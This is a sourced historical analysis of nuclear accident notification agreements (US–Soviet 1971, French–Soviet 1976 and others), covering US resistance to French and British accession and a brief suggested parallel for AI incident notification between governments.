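# How agreements to report nuclear accidents spread from the US–Soviet pair to France, Britain, India and Pakistan, and what this suggests for AI incidents

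## The 1971 US–Soviet agreement and how accident notification works

In an accident agreement, nuclear-armed states promise to guard against accidents with their own nuclear weapons, and to tell each other at once if an accident could look like an attack or do harm. The United States and the Soviet Union made the first one in 1971. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) counts only three more since: France and the Soviet Union in 1976, Britain and the Soviet Union in 1977, and India and Pakistan in 2007. That makes four pairs of nuclear-armed states, which scholars call "dyads", with such an agreement.

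### How an accident can look like an attack

The danger comes from how little time there is to judge a warning. Dumbacher writes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that an intercontinental missile from Russia needs roughly thirty minutes to reach the continental United States, and in that time American officers have to spot it, check the warning against several sources and pass it up to the president. *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate*, a brief from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), gives the president at most twelve minutes to decide. NTI's *Launch Under Attack* gives two or three, assuming the president wants to fire land-based missiles before the incoming ones destroy them. The president doesn't have to fire that early. American forces could absorb a first strike and still answer it, as Dumbacher points out, and waiting lowers the chance of retaliating against a false alarm. But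 a rival still has to take into account that the president could fire on warning.

Accidents with nuclear weapons were frequent enough in the 1960s to make the worry concrete. From the late 1950s, the United States built bombs with the nuclear material sealed inside, whereas earlier designs kept it in a separate capsule until arming. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, notes that sealed weapons were involved in the major accidents at Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and Thule, Greenland, in 1968. At Goldsboro, a B-52 bomber lost two hydrogen bombs as it crashed. *Final Switch Goldsboro 1961* (2013) discusses a document reporting that a government expert who later reviewed the case concluded that at least one of the bombs had come close to exploding, and that a single low-voltage switch had prevented it. No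 accident has yet caused a nuclear explosion, which the National Security Archive attributes to luck.

A stray missile could convince the other side that an attack has begun. A government can also misread its own accident. The B-52 that crashed near Thule was there to keep watch on a missile-warning radar. The political scientist Scott Sagan has pointed out that if it had hit the radar instead of the sea ice, American commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the aircraft together, which is also what they would have seen in a surprise attack on the base with conventional weapons. Sometimes the event involves neither rival's weapons. In 1995, Alberque and colleagues recount, Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for American submarine-launched missiles.

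A notice helps by explaining an accident before the other side reaches its own conclusion. The government that owns the weapon must learn of the accident, see that a rival might misread it, and get word through in time. The rival must then believe the message, even though a government planning a surprise attack would have every reason to send the same one. An agreement cannot remove that doubt, but it can settle in advance which events call for a message and where to send it, so that officials don't spend the first minutes deciding.

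### The text, article by article

Alberque and colleagues trace the 1971 agreement to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), where Moscow wanted safeguards against unauthorised launches, common action against attacks by third parties, and limits on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft, while Washington proposed the notifications that ended up in the text. The National Security Council's *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War* (1971) records that in August 1971 President Nixon authorised the American delegation to conclude it as a separate executive agreement without waiting for the rest of SALT, though Washington had to consult its allies and Congress before signing.

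The United States and the Soviet Union signed the agreement in Washington on 30 September 1971, and it took effect that day. It is short, with nine articles, the last of which only covers entry into force (U.S. Department of State, *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, 1971).

**Article 1** covers prevention. Each side agrees to maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its existing organisational and technical arrangements against accidental or unauthorised use of the nuclear weapons it controls. The article sets no technical standard and does not require either side to describe its safeguards to the other.

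Article 2, the core of the agreement, requires each party to notify the other immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Because the detonation need only be possible, the duty can apply before an explosion. The party whose weapon is involved must also make every effort to render the weapon harmless or destroy it before it causes damage.

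The agreement's wording leaves room for argument about particular cases. Goldsboro plainly involved a possible detonation, but it is harder to say whether two bombs in a North Carolina field could have created a risk of nuclear war. Perhaps they could not have in a calm period. During a crisis, an unexplained nuclear explosion on American soil might well have created that risk, and the Americans themselves would have been in danger of mistaking it for an attack.

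**Article 3** requires each party to notify the other immediately when its missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects, or when there are signs of interference with those systems or the communications that serve them, if the occurrence could create a risk of nuclear war between the two countries. The duty falls on the government that detects the problem, whoever caused it. In Sagan's version of the Thule crash, American commanders would have had to tell Moscow that their radar had stopped working and they did not know why. The article would also cover the Norwegian rocket while Russian officers could not identify it. This is a lot to ask of a military organisation, which must admit to its adversary that its warning system may have failed or be mistaken.

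**Article 4** covers planned missile launches rather than accidents. Each party must give advance notice of launches that will go beyond its own territory in the direction of the other party. The article does not say how far in advance, or what the notice must contain. The United States and the Soviet Union specified both in a separate 1988 agreement, which covers every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, in any direction, and requires at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area. Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption to the 1988 agreement since it took effect. Russia notified the United States before it fired its Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in November 2024, when most other arms control between the two countries had collapsed.

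**Article 5** covers unexplained nuclear incidents not addressed in the earlier articles. Each party must act so as to reduce the chance that the other misinterprets its actions. It may also inform the other side or request information when it believes the danger of war warrants it, but it is not required to do so.

**Article 6** requires the parties to send urgent information primarily over the Direct Communications Link between Washington and Moscow, better known as the hotline. They can send other information by any channel they choose, including diplomatic ones.

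A hotline is a dedicated link between two governments or militaries for urgent messages. The US–Soviet hotline dates from June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly the two leaderships reached each other. In the 1963 memorandum, reproduced in FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), each government promised to keep its end running and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. The United States used the link during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war to prevent misunderstanding of its fleet movements in the Mediterranean, according to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*, and the link was used again in the 1973 war. On the day they signed the accident agreement, the two governments also agreed to add satellite circuits to the hotline, which began operating in January 1978, more than six years later.

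The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) set up a centre in each capital, and since April 1988 the two sides have used these centres to exchange routine Article 4 launch notices. The hotline remains reserved for heads of government. The 1987 agreement did not move the urgent Article 2 and 3 notices to the centres, so under the 1971 text those should still go by hotline. Messages between the centres are confidential unless both sides agree otherwise, which limits what outsiders can learn about how well the system works.

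Article 7 provides for consultations "as mutually agreed" on how the agreement is working and on possible amendments, but sets no schedule. The two sides returned to the text at least once, in June 1985, when they signed two "common understandings", one of them on the 1971 agreement, in the standing commission that reviewed their arms treaties. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* reports that an American official told reporters the understandings broke no new ground.

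Article 8 gives the 1971 agreement unlimited duration. The agreement has no withdrawal clause, whereas either side can leave the 1987 agreement on twelve months' notice. The 1971 agreement also has no accession clause, which would let other states join, and the United States did not want further parties. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* lists the agreement as still in force in January 2020.

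### Trigger, threshold, channel and duration

Any agreement of this kind has to specify four things: the trigger, or the kind of event that creates a duty to notify; the threshold, or how serious or far-reaching that event must be; the channel used to send the message; and the duration, including whether the agreement needs renewal. The 1971 agreement has unlimited duration, but its trigger, threshold and channel vary from article to article.

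| Article | Trigger | Threshold | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident with a possible nuclear detonation | Could create a risk of nuclear war | Hotline |
| 3 | Unidentified objects on missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems or their communications | Could create a risk of nuclear war between the two countries | Hotline |
| 4 | Planned missile launch | Goes beyond national territory towards the other party | Any route at first; the risk reduction centres since 1988 |
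| 5 | Other unexplained nuclear incidents | The party's own view that a message is warranted; no duty to send one | Hotline if urgent |

Article 4 differs from the others in having a geographic threshold. It applies to missiles that head out of the country towards the other party, whose radars will usually show whether one has done so. Articles 2 and 3 require someone to judge whether an event "could create a risk" of nuclear war, but the text does not specify who. In practice each government judges for itself, as it does under Article 1 when deciding whether its safeguards suffice. Nobody inspects the safeguards or verifies reports, an unreported accident might go undetected, and there is no penalty for failing to report one.

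A government that has just lost control of a warhead near a nervous rival badly wants to be believed, so it needs no inspector to make it report the accident. Under a treaty that limits weapons, by contrast, a government can gain an advantage by cheating, so the other side wants inspectors. The incentive to report is weaker for smaller accidents, where a government can hope that nobody noticed and a report would only embarrass it or reveal something secret. Because Articles 2 and 3 set a high threshold, the duty covers only cases where self-interest already favours reporting. That probably made the agreement easy to sign, but it also means that the text adds little in the cases governments are most tempted to hide.

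Diplomats often call such arrangements confidence-building measures, meaning steps that make a rival's conduct easier to interpret without limiting its weapons. The term is used loosely. Russia Matters lists the 1971 agreement under the prevention of military incidents and reserves "confidence-building" for measures such as the risk reduction centres, while India and Pakistan negotiated their accident agreement in talks on nuclear confidence-building measures.

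### The agreements that followed

On 16 July 1976, the French and Soviet foreign ministers exchanged identical letters on preventing accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. These letters, which *Agreement on Prevention of Accidental or Unauthorized Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1977) reprints, are the whole agreement. Britain and the Soviet Union concluded an agreement on the prevention of accidental nuclear war on 10 October 1977. India and Pakistan signed theirs on 21 February 2007, exactly eight years after promising in a memorandum at Lahore to negotiate one. None of the three agreements kept the US–Soviet duty to announce missile launches.

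| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1963 | The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline |
| 1966–67 | France, then Britain, set up hotlines with Moscow |
| 1971 | The United States and the Soviet Union sign the first accident agreement; India and Pakistan link their directors of military operations by hotline (some sources say 1965) |
| 1976 | France and the Soviet Union exchange letters |
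| 1977 | Britain and the Soviet Union sign their agreement |
| 1987–88 | Washington and Moscow agree on risk reduction centres, then on wider notice of missile launches |
| 1999 | India and Pakistan promise an accident agreement at Lahore |
| 2005 | India and Pakistan agree to announce ballistic missile tests |
| 2007 | India and Pakistan sign their accident agreement |

Governments may soon face a similar problem with artificial intelligence, and these agreements are a worked example. AI incident notification would mean one government telling another about a serious malfunction, misuse, theft or loss of control of an AI system. Two governments that wanted to promise this would have to choose which events to report, how serious they must be, which channel to use and how long the agreement would last. They would also have to decide whether other countries could join, and on what terms. The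 nuclear agreements offer decades of experience with whom to include. Moscow is a party to three of the four, and no state has ever joined an agreement made by another pair.

The channels built for nuclear messages already carry other kinds. According to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), the American centre operates around the clock, handling communications under 13 treaties and agreements with more than 50 foreign partners besides Russia. These cover conventional, chemical and cyber matters as well as nuclear ones. In 2013 the United States and Russia decided to use the link between their centres to keep a misunderstood cyber incident from turning into a crisis. They also set up a working group on cyber security that year, but Russia Matters lists it as suspended in the wake of the Ukraine crisis.

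## Why France and Britain could not join the US–Soviet agreement

The United States deliberately left an accession clause out of the 1971 agreement. France and Britain asked about joining anyway, and a few declassified papers from the office of Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, show what American officials thought of the idea.

### The French and British inquiries

The subject of France joining the agreement first came up in September 1971, the month of the signing, when the French foreign minister, Maurice Schumann, was visiting the United States and the United Nations. American officials agreed then to play it down, as Kissinger's aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt reminded him in a memorandum of 6 March 1972, *French Interest in Adhering to US-Soviet Accident Agreement*.

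By then the French had returned to the question of joining the 1971 agreement. After a trip to Moscow, Hervé Alphand, the top official at the French foreign ministry, told the American ambassador in Paris, Arthur Watson, that the French had raised the matter with the Soviets and were seriously considering joining.

The State Department cabled Watson on 3 March. It wanted no doubt about the American position on accession by France or any other country, and asked Watson to suggest that the French embassy in Washington raise the matter there. It listed British "queries on this same question of accession" among the difficulties. The file does not mention the British inquiry anywhere else, so it does not show who asked, or whether Britain wanted to join or only to know whether it could.

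The cable went out without the White House clearance that Sonnenfeldt had requested. Kissinger therefore wrote privately to Watson on 11 March, explaining the reasons for the refusal so that President Pompidou would understand them. The same day, Kissinger directed an interagency committee to draft a frank statement of why the United States opposed further parties. American diplomats were to use it only if the French asked again, since Nixon did not want to raise the subject himself. The Americans were careful about tone because Pompidou was already annoyed about a separate matter, American monetary policy.

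The request was unusual for France. Klein (1972) noted in *Désarmement ou « Arms Control »* that France had left its chair at the Geneva disarmament conference empty since 1962, and that many observers had concluded it did not care about disarmament. Yet it was now considering a text that the two superpowers had written without it. Sonnenfeldt could only guess at the motive, but thought the French might see an agreement with Moscow as a matter of security, self-respect, or both.

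### China and the allies

Kissinger's main reason for keeping other countries out of the agreement was China. He told Watson that the Soviets had tried throughout the talks to draft the text so that others could join. The Americans resisted because they "sensed" that Moscow was looking for a way to isolate China, which was unlikely to sign. Sonnenfeldt also ranked the concern about China above any concern about allies.

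Neither man wrote down how an agreement about accidents could isolate China, but the reasoning can easily be reconstructed. Five states had nuclear weapons in 1971: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. If the agreement had been open to all five, and Britain and France had joined, China would have been the only nuclear power refusing to promise to prevent and report accidents. Moscow could then have cited that refusal at the United Nations as proof of Chinese recklessness, using an agreement the United States had also signed. China would have had trouble justifying its refusal because the terms were so modest. A closed agreement avoided this problem because China was not asked to sign.

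Washington had a lot at stake in its relations with Beijing at the time. Kissinger made his first visit there, in secret, in July 1971, while the Americans and Soviets were finishing the text of the accident agreement. Nixon followed in February 1972, and Sonnenfeldt's memorandum is dated about a week after Nixon's return.

The suspicion also had some basis in what Soviet negotiators had already proposed. The journalist Robert Kleiman (1973), citing a history of the SALT negotiations, reports in *The Real Question…Europe's Security” VII. Preventing Nuclear War* that the Soviet side made a formal proposal in July 1970 for the two superpowers to act together against a "provocative" attack by another nuclear power. They would stop the attack or, if they were too late, jointly punish it. The Soviet side never explained what would count as provocative. Washington refused immediately and told its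 NATO allies, two of which had their own nuclear weapons. An accident agreement that other countries could sign was a far milder idea, but the Soviets raised it in the same negotiations, just after asking the Americans for something close to an alliance against China.

The other reason was that the agreement did not suit relations between allies. If France had joined, Washington and Paris would have owed each other the same urgent warnings that each owed Moscow, as though either might mistake the other's accident for an attack. Kissinger thought such problems "hardly likely to arise between allies" in close contact, and feared that a multilateral agreement would complicate relations with them. The United States and France were also discussing nuclear safety privately. A cable from Secretary of State William Rogers (1971), in *Military Relations with France*, contained the text of a letter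 on exchanging safety information. Sonnenfeldt did not want an agreement between allies to look identical to one between antagonists.

This is a fair objection to the form of the French request, but it does not address its substance. The French had raised the matter with Moscow, and the danger was that France or the Soviet Union would misread an accident. Kissinger in effect conceded this in his message, where he left it entirely up to the French whether to negotiate their own agreement with the Soviets and offered to share American experience if they did. Sonnenfeldt thought the United States could not prevent such an agreement and should not try.

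Accession would also have meant rewriting parts of the text. Article 3 refers to a risk of nuclear war between "the two countries", and Article 6 relies on the Washington–Moscow hotline, which did not connect to Paris or London. The State Department cable listed the agreement's "final form and language" among the difficulties, which may refer to such passages. But negotiators could have solved these drafting problems with a short protocol if Washington had wanted France to join.

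### Moscow approaches Britain in 1973

The question arose again over a different agreement, the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed on 22 June 1973. The two governments promised to avoid military confrontations and to consult each other urgently whenever relations between them, or with other countries, seemed to risk nuclear conflict. The agreement did not require them to report accidents.

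Moscow then invited Britain to "accede". Fred Iklé, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, reported the invitation to Kissinger in *Soviet Activities on the U.S./Soviet Agreement for the Prevention of Nuclear War*. He expected similar approaches, possibly to other friends of the United States, whose answers Washington would find hard to control. The Soviets had already pressed the Americans to present the agreement jointly at the Geneva disarmament conference. That could lead to a United Nations resolution urging all states, or all nuclear powers, to accede to it, support it or negotiate something similar. Iklé thought the Soviets might have designed both the invitations and the Geneva proposal to isolate China. The memorandum thus adds a step missing from the 1972 papers, a public campaign in which each new endorsement would make China's absence more conspicuous.

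Iklé recommended telling Moscow firmly, as soon as possible, that the agreement was a matter between two governments, that it had no provision for accession, and that neither party should solicit endorsements without the other's full consent. The State Department was also preparing a telegram to discourage London from replying positively, though Iklé did not expect a positive reply anyway.

The objection may never have reached Moscow. According to a note attached to the memorandum, William Hyland of Kissinger's staff indicated on 10 November that it needed no further action. The memorandum is therefore good evidence of the arms control agency's fears, but weaker evidence of what the United States did.

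It was also somewhat awkward to insist that the 1973 agreement was purely bilateral. In May, Kissinger had given Chinese diplomats an annotated draft, which survives with a *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973). According to its notes, the Americans had extended every obligation between the two parties to third countries and had removed one sentence for being "too bilateral in nature". Third countries would therefore benefit from the promises without becoming parties to them. This was legally consistent, but it might have seemed less so to the British, who were being told to stay out of an agreement that covered their own relations with Moscow.

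Most US allies disliked the agreement in any case. Only the leaders of West Germany, France and Britain learned of it before the signing, according to a German minister whom Kleiman cites, and they had to keep it secret. In July the West German foreign and defence ministers each travelled to Washington. Their government wanted to know whether the Americans would now have to consult the Soviets before defending an ally under attack. If Britain had signed, it would have endorsed the arrangement that worried the West Germans. This probably did more to keep Britain out than any American telegram.

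### What Moscow may have wanted

It seems fairly certain that the Soviet Union wanted other countries to join. Kissinger reported this about the 1971 text and Iklé about the 1973 one, and their accounts are consistent. The Americans inferred that Moscow's motive was to isolate China, but the papers quote no Soviet official saying so. Kissinger wrote that the Americans "sensed" this motive, and Iklé wrote that the Soviet moves "could be" designed for that purpose.

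Kissinger also had a diplomatic reason to blame Soviet tactics. His message to Watson was meant for Pompidou, and this explanation was more tactful than telling France that Washington had no interest in its joining. Sonnenfeldt's memorandum is stronger evidence because it was internal. It gives the same reason, so the concern about China was probably genuine, whether or not Washington was right about Soviet tactics.

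Soviet conduct at the time doesn't show whether Moscow wanted China to take part in nuclear talks. In the summer of 1971 Moscow proposed a conference of all five nuclear powers. China publicly rejected the proposal in August, and the United States replied coolly, saying among other things that all five must be willing to attend. Someone who already distrusted Moscow would conclude that it made the proposal in order to have it refused, but a Soviet government that wanted China to attend would have made the same proposal.

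A simpler explanation for the 1971 drafting is that Moscow wanted prompt notice of French and British accidents because both countries' weapons could reach Soviet territory. It later made agreements with both countries that China was not asked to join, which suggests that it wanted the notices themselves.

The Soviet Union may also have hoped for an advantage in arms control. *Beyond the Bilateral* (Zubenko 2025) traces a dispute that has recurred since the first SALT talks over whether negotiations between Washington and Moscow should take the British and French arsenals into account. British and French signatures on a SALT text would have helped the Soviet side argue that they should. This motive is conjecture, but no more so than the American theory about China, and the Soviet Union could easily have had both motives.

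### Did China need a closed text?

Kissinger was right that China would not have signed. On 16 August 1971, six weeks before the signing, he described the draft agreement to Huang Chen, the Chinese ambassador in Paris. In *My August 16 Meeting With the Chinese Ambassador in Paris*, Kissinger told Nixon that he had stressed that the draft did not mention third countries and had said the United States would sign a similar agreement with China.

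Kissinger repeated the offer in Beijing that October. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, Beijing, October 22, 1971* (1971) records him telling Premier Zhou Enlai that Washington had refused a clause making the accident agreement applicable to other countries. He added that the agreement would not restrict Chinese military operations and that he was making no formal proposal. Zhou replied that the matter "does not arise for us", because China's weapons were still experimental and it had already promised not to use them first. Those reasons would have applied equally to a five-country agreement.

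But Zhou did not seem troubled. He said China regarded an agreement as correct if it eased tension, rested on equality and benefited the people of the world. He accepted the offer of the text for reference and thanked Kissinger for adding to China's knowledge of the field. The exchange shows that China could decline the substance of a private offer without a quarrel. It does not prove that Zhou would have taken an open agreement as calmly, since Kissinger had just told him that there wasn't one.

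China, by contrast, objected in August 1972 to a Soviet proposal that the superpowers promise not to use nuclear weapons against each other. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1972) records that China's ambassador to the United Nations, Huang Hua, read Kissinger a statement calling such an agreement impermissible, whether between the two powers or among all the nuclear countries. Huang complained that the proposal would leave the superpowers free to threaten everyone else and divide up the world. A duty to report a lost bomb gives nobody that freedom, so China's rejection of even a wider no-use agreement does not justify having kept the accident agreement closed to other countries.

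Washington also reassured Beijing in other ways. At the August 1972 meeting Kissinger promised that the United States would join no agreement that tended to isolate China, and he kept the Chinese supplied with drafts of what became the 1973 agreement. Most NATO governments had seen no drafts, but Kissinger said in May 1973 that the Chinese had received every earlier one.

The text could also have taken a middle course on accession by admitting new parties only if both existing ones agreed. This would have let France in while giving Washington a veto over anyone else. The safeguard would have been imperfect, because Moscow could still have publicly urged China to apply, and the Americans would have looked odd opposing Britain's accession after accepting France's. It would still have met most of the French request, but the papers do not show that anyone in Washington considered it.

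The American argument is hardest to reconcile with the outcome. By October 1977 France and Britain each had an accident agreement with Moscow, which left China as the only one of the five nuclear powers without one. An open agreement would probably have had the same result, and Kissinger had told the French in 1972 that they were free to help bring it about. Keeping the agreement closed did prevent it from becoming a single document that Moscow could urge China to sign. It also gave Kissinger a favour to report in Beijing when he badly wanted one. These benefits were real, but they fall well short of showing that China would have suffered if France had been allowed to join.

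### What the refusal cost

The separate agreements seem to have lost little safety compared with a single one. A single agreement among the four countries would have created a duty to notify within six pairs. The separate agreements created it within three, all of them including Moscow. They left out the pairs among the United States, Britain and France, which were the least likely to misread each other's accidents.

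It is harder to judge how much the American refusal delayed the French and British agreements. More than four years passed between Kissinger's message to Watson and the French–Soviet exchange of letters of July 1976. France could have opened talks with Moscow at any point in between, so the refusal cannot account for all of that time. Britain did not seem to be in a hurry either. According to Hansard (1976), the official record of debates, a member of Parliament asked in July 1976 whether Britain would propose something similar, and the minister Roy Hattersley answered that the government would study the French agreement once it was concluded and then consider the matter. France and Britain also had hotlines to Moscow throughout, so they could have reported an accident without any agreement.

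France and Britain's separate agreements with the Soviet Union cover less than the 1971 US–Soviet agreement. They do not require notice of missile launches. If France had joined the 1971 agreement, it would presumably have had to exchange such notice with the Soviet Union under Article 4.

The larger loss was that other governments had no agreement to join later. A government that refuses an open agreement can still sign the finished text years afterwards, but if the agreements are closed, it has to find a partner and negotiate. After Zhou politely refused in 1971, China had only an informal American offer, which depended on the goodwill of whoever was in office. The idea of a common text survived for a while. A British Foreign Office file, *Eastern European and Soviet Department* (1982), includes papers on a draft five-power agreement to prevent accidental nuclear war.

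## The French–Soviet exchange of letters of 1976

When Washington turned France away in 1972, France already had the kind of nuclear force that accident agreements are meant for. It had tested a bomb in 1960 and put nuclear-armed Mirage IV bombers on alert in 1964. In *France*, a study of French nuclear command, Pelopidas (2019) traces the president's authority over those bombers to a 1964 decree. France added land-based missiles in 1971 and missile submarines in 1972, and missiles, unlike bombers, cannot be recalled after launch.

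France also controlled this force alone. In March 1966 President de Gaulle announced that French forces would leave NATO's integrated command, and he told the allies to remove their troops and headquarters from France. France stayed in the alliance, but no American officer had a say over French weapons. If Soviet radar operators had seen a missile rise from a French submarine, only Paris could have explained the launch, and Washington might have been unable to tell Moscow even whose missile it was.

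A line for such a message already existed. De Gaulle visited Moscow in June 1966, and that November, three years after the US–Soviet hotline, the two governments agreed to link the Élysée Palace, the French president's residence, directly to the Kremlin. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook *World Armaments and Disarmament* (SIPRI, 1977) dates the accord to 9 November. For the next ten years France and the Soviet Union had a channel for urgent messages but no agreed list of events that obliged them to use it.

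### From the 1972 inquiry to the 1976 letters

Kissinger had told the French that they were free to make their own agreement with Moscow, but they took more than four years to do so. The only clue in the letters to what revived the idea is that each opens by referring to a conversation on 28 April 1976 between the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, and his Soviet counterpart, Andrei Gromyko. The two sides exchanged letters eleven weeks later, which is fast for a nuclear agreement, but they took most of the wording from the 1971 text.

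The rest of the explanation is circumstantial. President Pompidou died in April 1974, and his successor, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, continued détente with Moscow. He received Leonid Brezhnev at Rambouillet, outside Paris, in December 1974, about two weeks after Brezhnev had met President Ford in Vladivostok. JTA's *France, USSR Leaders Say Mideast Peace Not Possible Unless Israel Withdraws* noted that the French communiqué closely resembled the one from Vladivostok. Giscard went to Moscow in October 1975. In 1976 the two foreign ministries published a joint collection of documents, *Les relations franco-soviétiques* (Ministère des Affaires Etrangères, 1976), to show the public in both countries how well they had cooperated since 1965.

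An accident agreement suited this mood because France could promise to report accidents without limiting its nuclear force. It had refused to sign the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere and the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and it would not discuss limits on its own force. The foreign ministers exchanged their letters on 16 July 1976, between two French tests at Mururoa, in the Pacific, which SIPRI's list of nuclear explosions dates to 11 and 23 July.

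The Soviet Union had tried in 1971 to write a text that others could join, so it probably needed little persuading. It was also campaigning for many kinds of arms control. According to SIPRI's chronology, the Central Committee's report to the Soviet party congress in February 1976 called for a complete test ban, a ban on chemical weapons and a new agreement on strategic arms. France was unlikely to help with most of these, but an accident agreement was one of the few nuclear agreements Moscow could hope to sign with it.

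France may have wanted the agreement for status as much as for safety. The preamble of the 1971 agreement, in the U.S. Department of State's text, begins with the devastation that nuclear war would bring to all mankind. The 1976 letters have no such passage. They describe the initiative as in keeping with the "special responsibilities" of the two countries "as nuclear Powers", and Gromyko as well as Sauvagnargues signed that description of France. The wording fits Sonnenfeldt's guess that self-respect was one French motive, though it doesn't rule out worry about accidents.

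### The five clauses

Each letter contains the same five numbered clauses, which SIPRI prints in full.

Clause 1 requires each side to maintain "and, possibly, improve, as it deems necessary" its existing arrangements against accidental or unauthorised use of the nuclear weapons it controls. This is Article 1 of the 1971 agreement with "possibly" added. The English text is a translation, and "possibly" may stand for the French *éventuellement*, which is closer to "where appropriate", so the addition may weaken the clause less than it appears to.

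French arrangements for authenticating launch orders had recently failed. The president authenticates an order with a secret code, and when Pompidou died nobody could find it. Pelopidas cites a French general, Pierre Caubel, who recalled that the strategic air forces received a message telling them to ignore any order from the presidency. The code was apparently in Pompidou's safe, whose combination had changed the week before, and a locksmith from the intelligence services had to open it. The forces acted cautiously, as a safeguard against unauthorised use should make them do, but for a time they had no reliable way to tell a genuine order from a false one. Clause 1 did not oblige France to tell Moscow about the lapse or to show that it had fixed the problem.

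Under clause 2, each side must immediately tell the other about an accident or unexplained event that might set off one of its own nuclear weapons, if the event also "could be construed as likely to have harmful effects on the other Party".

The second test, harm to the other country, is broader than the 1971 agreement's test of whether an incident could create a risk of nuclear war. If a French warhead had exploded by accident in France during a calm year, Soviet leaders might never have suspected an attack, but fallout could have drifted east. The French–Soviet text would cover that accident, while the 1971 wording might not. The phrase "could be construed" also pushes the reporting government to consider how the other government will see the accident. But the reporting government still judges whether an accident meets the test, and it need not report one whose effects stay within its borders.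 A Mirage IV that crashed and burned on a French runway would probably not qualify.

In other respects clause 2 is narrower. It covers only the two parties' own weapons, whereas the 1971 text refers to "a nuclear weapon" without naming an owner. It also omits the duty to make every effort to disarm or destroy a weapon before it does damage. Nor does it mention unauthorised use, although the agreement's title and first clause do. If an officer launched a missile without orders and the government knew at once who had done it, the launch would be neither accidental nor, strictly, unexplained, so clause 2 would not cover it. It is hard to imagine either government staying silent on those grounds, but the 1971 text has no such gap.

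An episode that apparently took place at the Orange air base in 1966 shows how the clause might work. According to Pelopidas, a short circuit caused a screen to display a false order for a wartime take-off, and a pilot took off with a nuclear weapon. He refused the first requests to return because they did not follow the protocol, and he turned back when he ran short of fuel. Robert Galan, a former pilot in the same force, thinks the landing was very dangerous because those early bombs were so sensitive. If this had happened after July 1976, France would almost certainly have owed Moscow an immediate message, because the cause was accidental, the bomb could have exploded, and the pilot believed that he was at war.

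The president might not have known there was anything to report, however. Admiral Philippon, de Gaulle's private chief of staff, admitted in his memoirs that he never told de Gaulle about the take-off. A duty between governments to report accidents depends on officers reporting their own mistakes to their superiors. Officers have the same reasons to keep quiet as a government has with its rival, and the letters do not address this.

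**Clause 3** covers conduct after any "unexplained nuclear incident", no matter whose weapon is involved. Each side must act so as to avoid, as far as possible, being misinterpreted by the other. If a warhead exploded at sea and neither government knew why, this clause would give France good reason to explain any dispersal of its bombers. Each side may also inform the other or ask for whatever information it considers necessary. The 1971 agreement ties such requests to the danger of war. The French–Soviet text drops that condition, which widens the right to ask, but neither side has a duty to answer.

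Clause 4 names the hotline between the Élysée and the Kremlin as the main channel for urgent information. Urgent messages therefore go to the French president, the only person in France who can order a nuclear strike. Pelopidas reports that a president would now most likely give that order from Jupiter, a command post under the Élysée.

Clause 5 commits France and the Soviet Union to consider together how they might improve their direct communications. Unlike the 1971 US–Soviet agreement on satellite circuits, it does not specify any improvements.

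The letters omit two duties that the United States and the Soviet Union had accepted in 1971. The first was to report unidentified objects detected by missile-warning systems, or interference with those systems. France had no warning network comparable to the superpowers', so the Soviet Union would have had to make nearly all of these reports. The second was to announce missile launches in the other side's direction. This duty would rarely have applied, because France fired its test missiles west over the Atlantic and the Soviet Union fired most of its own east towards Kamchatka and the Pacific. These omissions suggest that the negotiators adapted the 1971 text to the two countries' circumstances.

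### An agreement made of two letters

Two governments can make a binding treaty without both signing the same document. In an exchange of letters, one minister sets out the terms and proposes that the letter and the reply together form an agreement, and the other writes back accepting. Under international law, the exchange is binding if the governments meant it to be, and the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties expressly allows a treaty to consist of two or more related documents. France has never joined that convention, but this provision describes long-standing practice.

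The 1976 letters depart slightly from the usual pattern. Sauvagnargues and Gromyko each proposed that "this letter and your reply" should constitute an agreement, so on paper there are two offers and no acceptance. This seems to have made no difference. SIPRI gives 16 July as the date of entry into force, and the note to *Agreement on Prevention of Accidental or Unauthorized Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the reprint in *International Legal Materials*, treats the exchange as the agreement. The matching letters had a diplomatic advantage, since neither minister appeared to be answering a request from the other.

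An exchange of letters probably appealed to the French government because it made France the joint author of a new text rather than a late signatory to the US–Soviet agreement. It was also quick. The French constitution requires parliament to approve certain kinds of treaty, such as those that commit public money or change the law, and the letters did neither. The government could therefore bind France without a parliamentary debate on the nuclear force, which French presidents have treated as their own business. These are likely reasons, but no published French document confirms that they were decisive.

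The letters are so brief that they contain no clause on how long the agreement lasts, how to amend it or how to leave it, and they schedule no review meetings. Without an end date, the agreement is most naturally read as continuing indefinitely. It is less certain whether one side could withdraw alone. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, a state cannot leave a treaty with no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Whether the letters meet either condition is open to argument.

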